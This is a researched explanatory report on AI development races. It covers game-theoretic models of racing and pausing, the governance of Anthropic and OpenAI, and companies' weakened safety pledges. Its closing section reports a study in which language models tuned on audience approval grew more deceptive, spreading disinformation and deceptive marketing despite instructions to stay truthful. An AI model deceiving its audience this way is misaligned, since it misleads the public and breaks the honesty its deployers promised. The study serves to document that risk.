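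But these pressures may be weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and sometimes its developer can't either. Many of the people it could harm are not customers. Regulators need technical knowledge that they may lack, and companies can move to another country. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

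Customers probably reward safety that they can see. A business that uses an AI agent will soon notice if it deletes files or leaks data, and can switch to a competitor's. In that case, competition makes developers more careful. It does much less to prevent the harms that the race models address, which are rare disasters and harm to outsiders. The chemical industry's voluntary safety code, which was also meant to protect a reputation, is not an encouraging precedent.

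### Does speed have to cost safety?

All these models assume that a developer can go faster by being less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise says that developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety. None of the models measures how much faster, and participants in the experiment were simply told that Unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps instead of one.

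In the 2013 model, giving up all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, and µ measures how large differences in capability are relative to that gain. For two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising µ from 2 to 10 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to about 10%, because cutting corners then seldom changes who wins.

The assumption is most plausible for measures that delay a release, such as extra months of testing, and less plausible for work that also improves the product. An assistant that reliably does what its user intends is both safer and more useful, so a developer in a hurry may invest in reliability anyway. But even when safety research is useful in the long run, it can take staff and computing power away from other research.

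Being first may also be worth less than it is in the models. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of moving first. AI development may have no end point, in which case a company that fell behind could catch up later. Each company would still want to stay ahead, so the pressure might be milder but last longer.

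### Can talk of a race create one?

In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could make cooperation harder. People already use the race as an argument against restraint. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls this argument the standard answer to why developers don't stop until AI is safe, and quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

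The harm such talk can do depends on the game. It would change little in a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, though, a company might be careful if it is 80% sure that its rival will be, but rush if it has heard for years that its rival will never slow down. If both companies rushed for this reason, each would see the other rushing and conclude that the warnings were right. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield similarly consider their own assumption that companies care only about profit to be false and potentially self-fulfilling.

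The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment, people chose Unsafe more often after their rival did, which is consistent with it. But all the participants read the same instructions about competing for supremacy, so nobody knows whether they would have played more safely under a different description of the task. People may also talk about a race mainly because there is one, in which case changing the language would leave most of the pressure in place.

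What companies learn about each other could affect how careful they are more than whether their competition is called a "race". Hearing that a rival is close behind may lead a developer to cut corners, as in the 2013 model, while hearing that the rival would slow down if others did could make it more careful. A developer that hears only about its rival's progress may never learn that the rival is willing to slow down.

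## When would rival developers slow down together without being forced to?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both remarks in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why coordination is so hard. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without being forced to. In their model, the companies can do so if the danger is great enough and each sees soon enough what the other is doing. This result is theoretical and uses no data, so it depends on the model's assumptions.

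### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so racing for two units of time adds two units of capability. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk tends to grow as capability rises further above the threshold. Two firms that start at the threshold stay safe if both develop at speed *g*, which is called pacing.

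A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. In this worked example, each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the growth of its profit, each unit of its rival's subtracts 1, the discount rate is 3, and *g* is 1/2. Profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race, and at half that rate if both pace.

A stream of profit that starts at 1 is worth 1 / (discount rate + hazard − growth), where the hazard is the rate at which disaster strikes. For each firm, starting level with each other and with the threshold,

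- both pacing is worth 1 / (3 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.400
- both racing at a hazard *h* is worth 1 / (3 + *h* − 1) = 1 / (2 + *h*)

The hazard in a real race would rise over time, because the firms get further ahead of safety the longer they race. The paper therefore uses an effective hazard, which is the constant rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the changing one. In one example, the hazard starts at zero and passes 3 after one unit of time. The firms discount later profits so heavily that racing is worth as much to them as it would be under a constant hazard of 0.9.

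### Three regions of risk

A firm loses less by slowing down if its rival slows too. Dropping from full speed to half speed costs the firm 2 × 1/2 = 1 in profit growth. If the rival also slows, the firm regains 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the net cost is 0.5. These two costs, 0.5 and 1, are the cutoffs between the model's three regions. In general, the cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, where α is the gain from a firm's own capability and β is the loss from its rival's.

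| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | Only pacing |

At a hazard rate of 0.3, the chance of disaster is about 26% in each unit of time, so a race that never stops will eventually end in disaster. The firms still race, because each can secure a payoff of at least 0.435 by racing, whatever the other does, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Reassurance would not help, since they already understand each other perfectly and prefer to race.

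At 0.9, both developers would rather slow down together, but racing is also an equilibrium. The paper illustrates this with a firm that is level with the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows down and the rival catches up but keeps racing, the leader gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. The same calculation gives the leader 0.370 if the rival slows down after catching up. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to join in, so the situation resembles a stag hunt.

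Above 1, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never does, because the safety it gains is worth more than the lead it loses. Always racing then no longer makes sense.

Faster safety progress makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less speed. If *g* were 3/4, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. A constant hazard of 0.3 would then allow pacing, and one of 0.9 would rule out the plan of always racing. Patience also helps when the hazard rises over time, since patient firms care more about the dangerous later stages.

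Two firms that would have paced from the start may never slow down if they begin a little late. Once they have outrun safety, they must pause until it catches up, and during the pause they bear the risk without any growth in profit. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that two equally advanced firms would accept such a pause only if it lasted less than about 0.12 units of time. If safety needed longer to catch up, both would prefer to keep racing.

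### Why each firm has to see the other

Pacing at a hazard of 0.9 depends on each firm's ability to respond. To see this, imagine that both had to choose one speed and keep it for ever. With a constant hazard, the paper's payoffs give this game:

| | Other paces | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **Race** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm that paces alone gains no safety, because its rival's capability exceeds the threshold anyway. In the actual model, a firm that speeds up doesn't keep the 0.417, because its rival sees this and speeds up too. If the rival responds immediately, cheating yields only 0.345. One strategy that supports pacing is the grim trigger, which punishes cheating with a permanent race.

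*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a gloomier conclusion, largely because the labs it models can't respond in this way. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, and a voluntary pledge to go slower collapses because every lab gains by breaking it. Labs have an incentive to break the pledge in both papers, but the papers differ on whether anyone would notice in time.

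AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a breakthrough only months later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds this delay by assuming that a model becomes visible, and starts to produce both profit and risk, after a fixed lag *L*. A firm can then race in secret for *L* units of time and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out. The rival can never close that lead if both race from then on.

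How long can the lag be before cheating pays? With a constant hazard of 0.9, the cheat's payoff has two parts.

1. Before the rival finds out, the cheat's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard of 0.9, its value shrinks at a rate of 2.4. This period is worth (1 − e^(−2.4*L*)) / 2.4.
2. After that both race, which is worth 1/2.9 for each unit of profit the cheat has by then. The discounted amount is e^(−2.4*L*), so this period is worth e^(−2.4*L*) / 2.9.

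Together they come to 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4*L*), which rises from 0.345 with no lag toward 0.417 as the lag grows. Honest pacing is worth 0.400. The two are equal when e^(−2.4*L*) = 0.232, so *L* = 1.461 / 2.4, or about 0.61. We calculated this figure, and those for other hazards in the next table, from the paper's formula.

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
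| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

A lag of 0.61 gives the cheat a lead of about 0.30, enough to keep its profit 36% higher than if the rival had drawn level. The unit of time has no fixed length, so this result does not set a deadline for real inspectors. If the unit were ten years, the firms would be discounting at 30% a year and could tolerate a lag of six years. If it were one year, they would be discounting at 300% a year and could tolerate seven months. The general pattern is more useful than the specific figure. The smaller the danger, the faster the firms need to detect cheating, and below the lower cutoff no inspection is fast enough. Within the middle region, anything that shortens the lag helps, and the paper gives embedded evaluators as one example.

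### When better information backfires

The case for transparency is weaker when firms doubt each other's rationality. *Racing to Ruin* uses a simpler game, in which two firms develop at full speed until they choose to stop, and stopping is permanent. Only further development is dangerous, so the risk ends once both have stopped. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, and it is common knowledge that both are rational, the race ends by a definite point. Beyond that point, a firm whose rival has stopped would rather stop too, so each can stop, confident that the other will follow. The argument extends to more than two firms.

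Now suppose a rival might be the kind that never stops. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth about 1.2, so even a small chance of cooperation matters a lot. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, the outcome depends on the average delay before one firm learns that the other has stopped.

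- More than about 2.3 units of time: both may stop immediately, though both racing for ever is also an equilibrium.
- Between about 0.56 and 2.3: they race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Less than about 0.56: stopping first can pay, which limits how often two willing firms race for ever. With instant news the chance is at most 30%.

In the middle case, news that one firm has stopped reaches the other fast enough that each is tempted to wait and see, but too slowly to make stopping first worthwhile, so neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy cooperation that a larger improvement would restore. However, this problem seems to arise only when distrust is very deep. In this example, it disappears once each firm thinks there is more than about a 12% chance that the other is willing to stop.

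Information about how close the race is can also do harm, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also models a race in which each side decides once how much safety to give up for speed. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the race is never more dangerous when the sides know nobody's capability, not even their own, than when each knows only its own. Whether it is safer for each side to know its rival's capability as well depends on how decisive a lead is. In their main example, where enmity is strong, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own if a lead of 0.1, on a capability scale from 0 to 1.44, gives the leader less than about a 65% chance of winning. Above that threshold, knowing both is more dangerous.

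Cold War cases illustrate the dangers of both secrecy and openness. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Openness could have calmed that race, but it can also speed one up. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States, a close rival, learned that it was behind, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme to which he had given low priority. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they may have been chosen because they fit.

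The papers reach different conclusions about transparency mainly because the parties in them use it differently. States that choose once can use information only to judge whether cutting corners would win the race. Firms that keep adjusting can also use it to reward restraint. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager acknowledge that information plays a different role when agreements are possible. AI developers would find the two uses hard to separate, because almost any check that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace also reveals how close behind it is.

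Labs could go further in being open by publishing their research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that labs that publish every capability finding at once slow down to the pace that is best for all of them together, because none can get ahead by moving faster. This result requires complete and immediate publication, but labs could keep some findings private or gain a head start by delaying publication. Foreign competitors outside the arrangement could also use whatever the labs published.

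### Rivals who are not level

A leader who slows down to let its rival catch up loses its advantage whether or not the rival then cooperates. The example with a hazard of 0.9 shows how quickly this becomes a problem. The next table extends the earlier comparison (0.370, 0.345 and 0.340 for a lead of 0.1) to larger leads, assuming that the leader is level with the safety threshold and would otherwise race forever.

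| Lead in capability | Leader's profit compared with follower's | Confidence the leader needs that the rival will join in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 48% |
| 0.29 | 2.4 times | 100% |

A leader further ahead than this would keep racing even if it were certain that the rival would slow down after catching up. When the firms are close, the leader needs only modest confidence that the rival would slow down, so on this account close competitors are the best candidates for restraint. In the one-shot model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, close competitors are the most dangerous. Closeness makes cheating more tempting, but it also means that no firm has to give up much of a lead. Which effect matters more depends on whether the firms can watch and respond to each other.

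*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives another reason to worry about a gap between rivals. In its model, two states gradually learn how to use a dangerous technology. Each can wait, use a weak version it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. A capable state that is behind and would hate to lose may use the technology before it knows how to do so safely. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, it can be more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

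Enmity is the only condition in that model whose effect always runs in the same direction, since more of it never makes the race safer. A smaller gap between the leader and the laggard may raise or lower the risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note that outsiders might reduce the danger either by helping a frustrated laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They caution against treating this as general advice and suggest that reducing hostility may work better.

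Unequal rivals could also make a trade, as in *The IAEA Solution*, a related model by Stafford and Trager. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by ending it. The trade resembles the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Two AI companies would find it harder to decide which discoveries are safe to share, since the same research often has both safe and dangerous uses.

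### More firms, disputed risks and other people's losses

Assuming only two firms probably makes restraint look easier than it is. A single racing firm is enough to carry capability past the safety threshold, so each added firm is another that the others have to watch and trust. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three labs race. Two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four.

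If one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three almost stop, it falls to 6%. These percentages aren't very reliable, because the scenario's inputs are guesses and its labs can't react to one another over time. They still show why a company might doubt that its own restraint would achieve much.

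*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also assumes that both firms know the risk and agree about it. If they disagree, whether they race tends to depend on the more optimistic firm. In the worked example, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.3 expects a payoff of 0.435 from racing and will race, even if its rival is convinced the hazard is 0.9.

Uncertainty about the hazard makes firms less willing to hold back, even when both are equally uncertain. If both firms think the hazard is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5, and expect to learn nothing more, racing is worth 0.360 to them, the average of its value at 0.3 (0.435) and at 1.5 (0.286). If they knew the hazard was 0.9, midway between the two, racing would be worth only 0.345. They behave as if the hazard were about 0.78, because most of the value of racing comes from the case where it is fairly safe. Assuming a known risk therefore overstates how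 readily firms would hold back, though evidence that brought their estimates together could help as much as faster inspections.

The model assumes that safety progresses at a fixed speed, which could bias the result either way. If a slowdown freed researchers and computing power for safety work, the threshold would rise faster and pacing would be more attractive than the model implies. If safety researchers need the newest AI models to make progress, a slowdown would hold them back too. If firms could choose how much to spend on safety, they would be tempted to leave the work to others, since a higher threshold protects everyone.

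Better safety doesn't always reduce the danger when developers are racing. In one example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two states both hold back from the strongest version of a technology as long as each use has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If research lowers that chance below about 17%, both use the strongest version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds a milder effect. When every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also race harder, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, faster safety progress favours slowing down. Safety research seems most likely to encourage restraint when it lets companies stay safe without losing much speed, and least likely to when it makes a reckless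 choice somewhat less dangerous.

Companies may be more willing to slow down than the example suggests, because it assumes they count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also cared about the harm to society. The firms in the example race when the hazard is 0.3. At that hazard, a further loss *K* from a disaster has an expected discounted cost of *K* × 0.3 / (3 + 0.3), or about 0.09*K*. Racing is worth only 0.035 more than pacing, so a *K* of about 0.38 is enough to reverse the firms' preference. That is slightly less than the 0.40 that a firm is worth if both pace, so a company would prefer joint pacing if it minded the harm to everyone else about as much as the loss of its own business.

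The same arithmetic shows that the most profitable choice for companies can be far from what the public would want. The kind of catastrophe these papers consider would cost other people vastly more than one company is worth. The public would therefore want firms to pace even at hazards far below 0.5, but at those hazards two companies that considered only their profits would race even if they trusted each other completely. Companies that do cooperate would not necessarily choose the safe pace either. In the middle region, sufficiently patient firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

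## What have profit and rivalry done to AI companies' promises?

The models in the last two sections mostly assume that developers pursue profit. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to restrain that pursuit by giving people charged with protecting a public mission power over their boards, and most large developers have made public promises about safety. A well-designed board can protect a promise from shareholders who want higher profits, but it can do much less about a rival that takes the company's customers.

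### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It announced the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion before fees, although its plans had included some shares from existing holders (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion.

A frontier developer needs money mainly for computing power. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported that Anthropic had $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing, estimates all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the leases alone equal about six years of revenue.

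Anthropic could still afford a delay. According to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But it owes rent whether or not its next model is safe to release, and it can keep paying for years only if customers stay. A delay of a few months would cost it some profit, while a long pause that sent its customers to OpenAI could threaten its ability to pay the rent.

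### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before a public offering, Anthropic calls its structure "novel." The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It has five classes of stock.

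| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

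The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose four of its seven directors. The founders' share determines who fills the other three seats. Investors lost influence in the change. Holders of preferred shares previously elected one director themselves (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). The company warns that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

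This control could last a long time. The founders' share expires only when fewer than three of the seven have remained in their holding company for 90 days. After that, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies once used widely to slow hostile takeovers.

Shareholders who can't outvote the founders can still sell their shares, which can push the price down. A lower price means the company must issue more shares to raise the same amount. Raising $10 billion takes about 120 million new shares at $83 each, but 167 million at $60. A lower price also reduces the wealth of employees who hold stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to balance profit with a public purpose could lead some investors to value its shares less. The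 founders also have a personal stake in the price, since each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion.

Although the trust controls the board, it has limited power over a particular launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

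A large enough majority of stockholders can also overrule the trust, its lawyers wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and the required majority would grow over time. The trust agreement isn't public. On Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 filing, the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees. The structure therefore protects the mission very well from outside investors but rather poorly from the founders if they change their minds. Employees are also a risk, though a less obvious one, since they would lose money if a pause lowered the price of their stock.

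### OpenAI's foundation and its delayed listing

OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. This gives the foundation more direct power over launches than Anthropic's trust has. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the arrangement as the industry's strongest "mission-focused governance".

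OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates still makes the first decision about a release, so the committee has to intervene against management. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's other directors also sit on the business's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

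OpenAI's board used its legal powers to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him left. The episode shows that directors can have the legal right to act and still depend on people who own shares. It isn't evidence that investors defeated a safety decision, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety.

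OpenAI has not yet listed its shares. According to *OpenAI IPO Delayed to 2027 as Company Focuses on Self-Learning AI* (2026), a brief unsigned news summary, Altman told employees that the company was safer staying private while technology was changing unpredictably. The summary also mentions Anthropic's stronger growth figures as a factor, and an offer to buy back employees' shares at $687.69 each. Staying private means the stock market doesn't value OpenAI every day, but the company is still under pressure to be worth more each year, because its investors expect a return and it has to buy back shares to give its staff cash.

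### Can guardians do too much?

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that mission guardians can do too much as well as too little. The usual criticism is that they will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter know of only one company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that let self-appointed guardians override investors before OpenAI and Anthropic did. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two companies agreed on an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. It then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the board wanted.

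Fried, who has been an expert witness in a related dispute, and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left for ventures that could compete with it. Two cases are limited evidence, especially since the motives in one are disputed. Fried and Reiter's argument about competitors is stronger. They doubt that guardians at one or two developers would do the public much good, because developers without guardians would rush to take the profitable opportunities the others gave up.

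### What companies promised governments

Promises made by many companies at once could avoid that problem. In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more joined over the following year. They promised, for example, to test models for dangers before release, to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

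*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric for the eight commitments, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple, one of the late joiners, came last with 13%. The average score was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. It might guard its model weights well but publish nothing about how, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. It was also often unclear what would count as keeping a commitment, and the government set up no way to monitor compliance. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each. But they were also among the largest developers, with the most to publish and the most people watching, so their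 scores don't show that membership helps companies keep their promises.

The commitments made by 16 developers at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and later by four more, were easier to check in one respect, because each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The evaluation organization METR counted 12 companies with such policies in March 2025. Eight signatories, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, had apparently missed the deadline. xAI had published only a draft, and it took about six months to release a final version it had promised within three. These count as broken promises because the companies had agreed to a clear date and missed it.

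The signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. It is hard to say who has kept this promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company under pressure could raise its threshold without breaking the wording of the promise.

### Promises that depend on rivals

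When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

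OpenAI could use this clause without breaking its promise, because the promise is conditional. The condition is a little like tit for tat, but it's unlikely to deter anyone, because a developer that releases a dangerous system loses little if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response. Most of the extra risk falls on the public. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them, even if the others each stayed slightly more careful.

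Anthropic's commitment had a similar exception. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its safety procedures. A footnote added in October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Many people still understood the policy as a promise to stop even if other developers did not.

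Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new version dropped the commitment to pause and turned some other requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, including security meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. The company kept all its existing safeguards and added regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

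Anthropic openly cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a warning in the policy that developers "with the weakest protections would set the pace" if responsible ones stopped.

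The models in the previous section give this argument some support, since a firm that slows down alone often gains little safety in them. But in the three-lab scenario, the chance of catastrophe still fell considerably when one lab almost stopped. Anthropic has to assume that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it to conclude that stopping alone makes the world less safe. Anthropic may be right, but its rivals could believe the same about themselves.

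Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its promise, Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Whether it did depends partly on timing. Anthropic would effectively have broken the promise if it had rewritten the policy to avoid a pause after a model had already met the conditions for one. If it withdrew the promise before then, it revised a policy that had always allowed the board to make changes. The person who led the revision argues in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, but accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the company was committed to "binding ourselves to the mast".

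Even if Anthropic followed its own rules, the pledge did not serve its main purpose. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge because of those conditions. The pledge was also not a joint commitment in Margaret Gilbert's sense, so no other developer had grounds to object. The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitment on developing and deploying models, which Anthropic had signed. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

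### How outsiders rated the companies in 2026

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated commitments to pause. The table gives some of the grades that a panel of outside experts awarded in July for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

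| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F | F |
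| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | F | F |

Grades fell for four of the eight companies that had an earlier one, and rose only for Meta. Mistral and Z.ai had both signed the Seoul commitments, but well over a year after the deadline their safety frameworks got an F and a D-. The institute organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it is hardly neutral about the pace of AI, and a different panel might have graded more generously. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their grades. Anthropic still ranked first after dropping its best-known pledge, which suggests that the others had promised or done little.

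### What competition does to deployers

Deployers compete too, and a company that only wants its AI model to sell more can end up with one that lies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this in three simulated markets. Language models wrote sales pitches, election messages or social media posts, and other language models reacted as the audience. They then trained the writing models on what had won the audience over and measured how their messages changed.

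| Setting | Competitive gain | What rose with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | Disinformation, by 22.3%; populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | Disinformation, by 188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

Nobody told the models to deceive, but misleading messages won more often, so training on the winning messages produced more of them. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. A company deploying a model could therefore publish a sincere promise of honesty, include it in the model's instructions and still undermine it by tuning the model to increase sales. The writer Scott Alexander popularized Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition that makes people give up what they value.

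If every deployer tunes its model this way, most of the gains cancel out. Two candidates who both spread more disinformation, for example, can't both increase their share of the vote. They would face a collective action problem, and the public would be worse informed.

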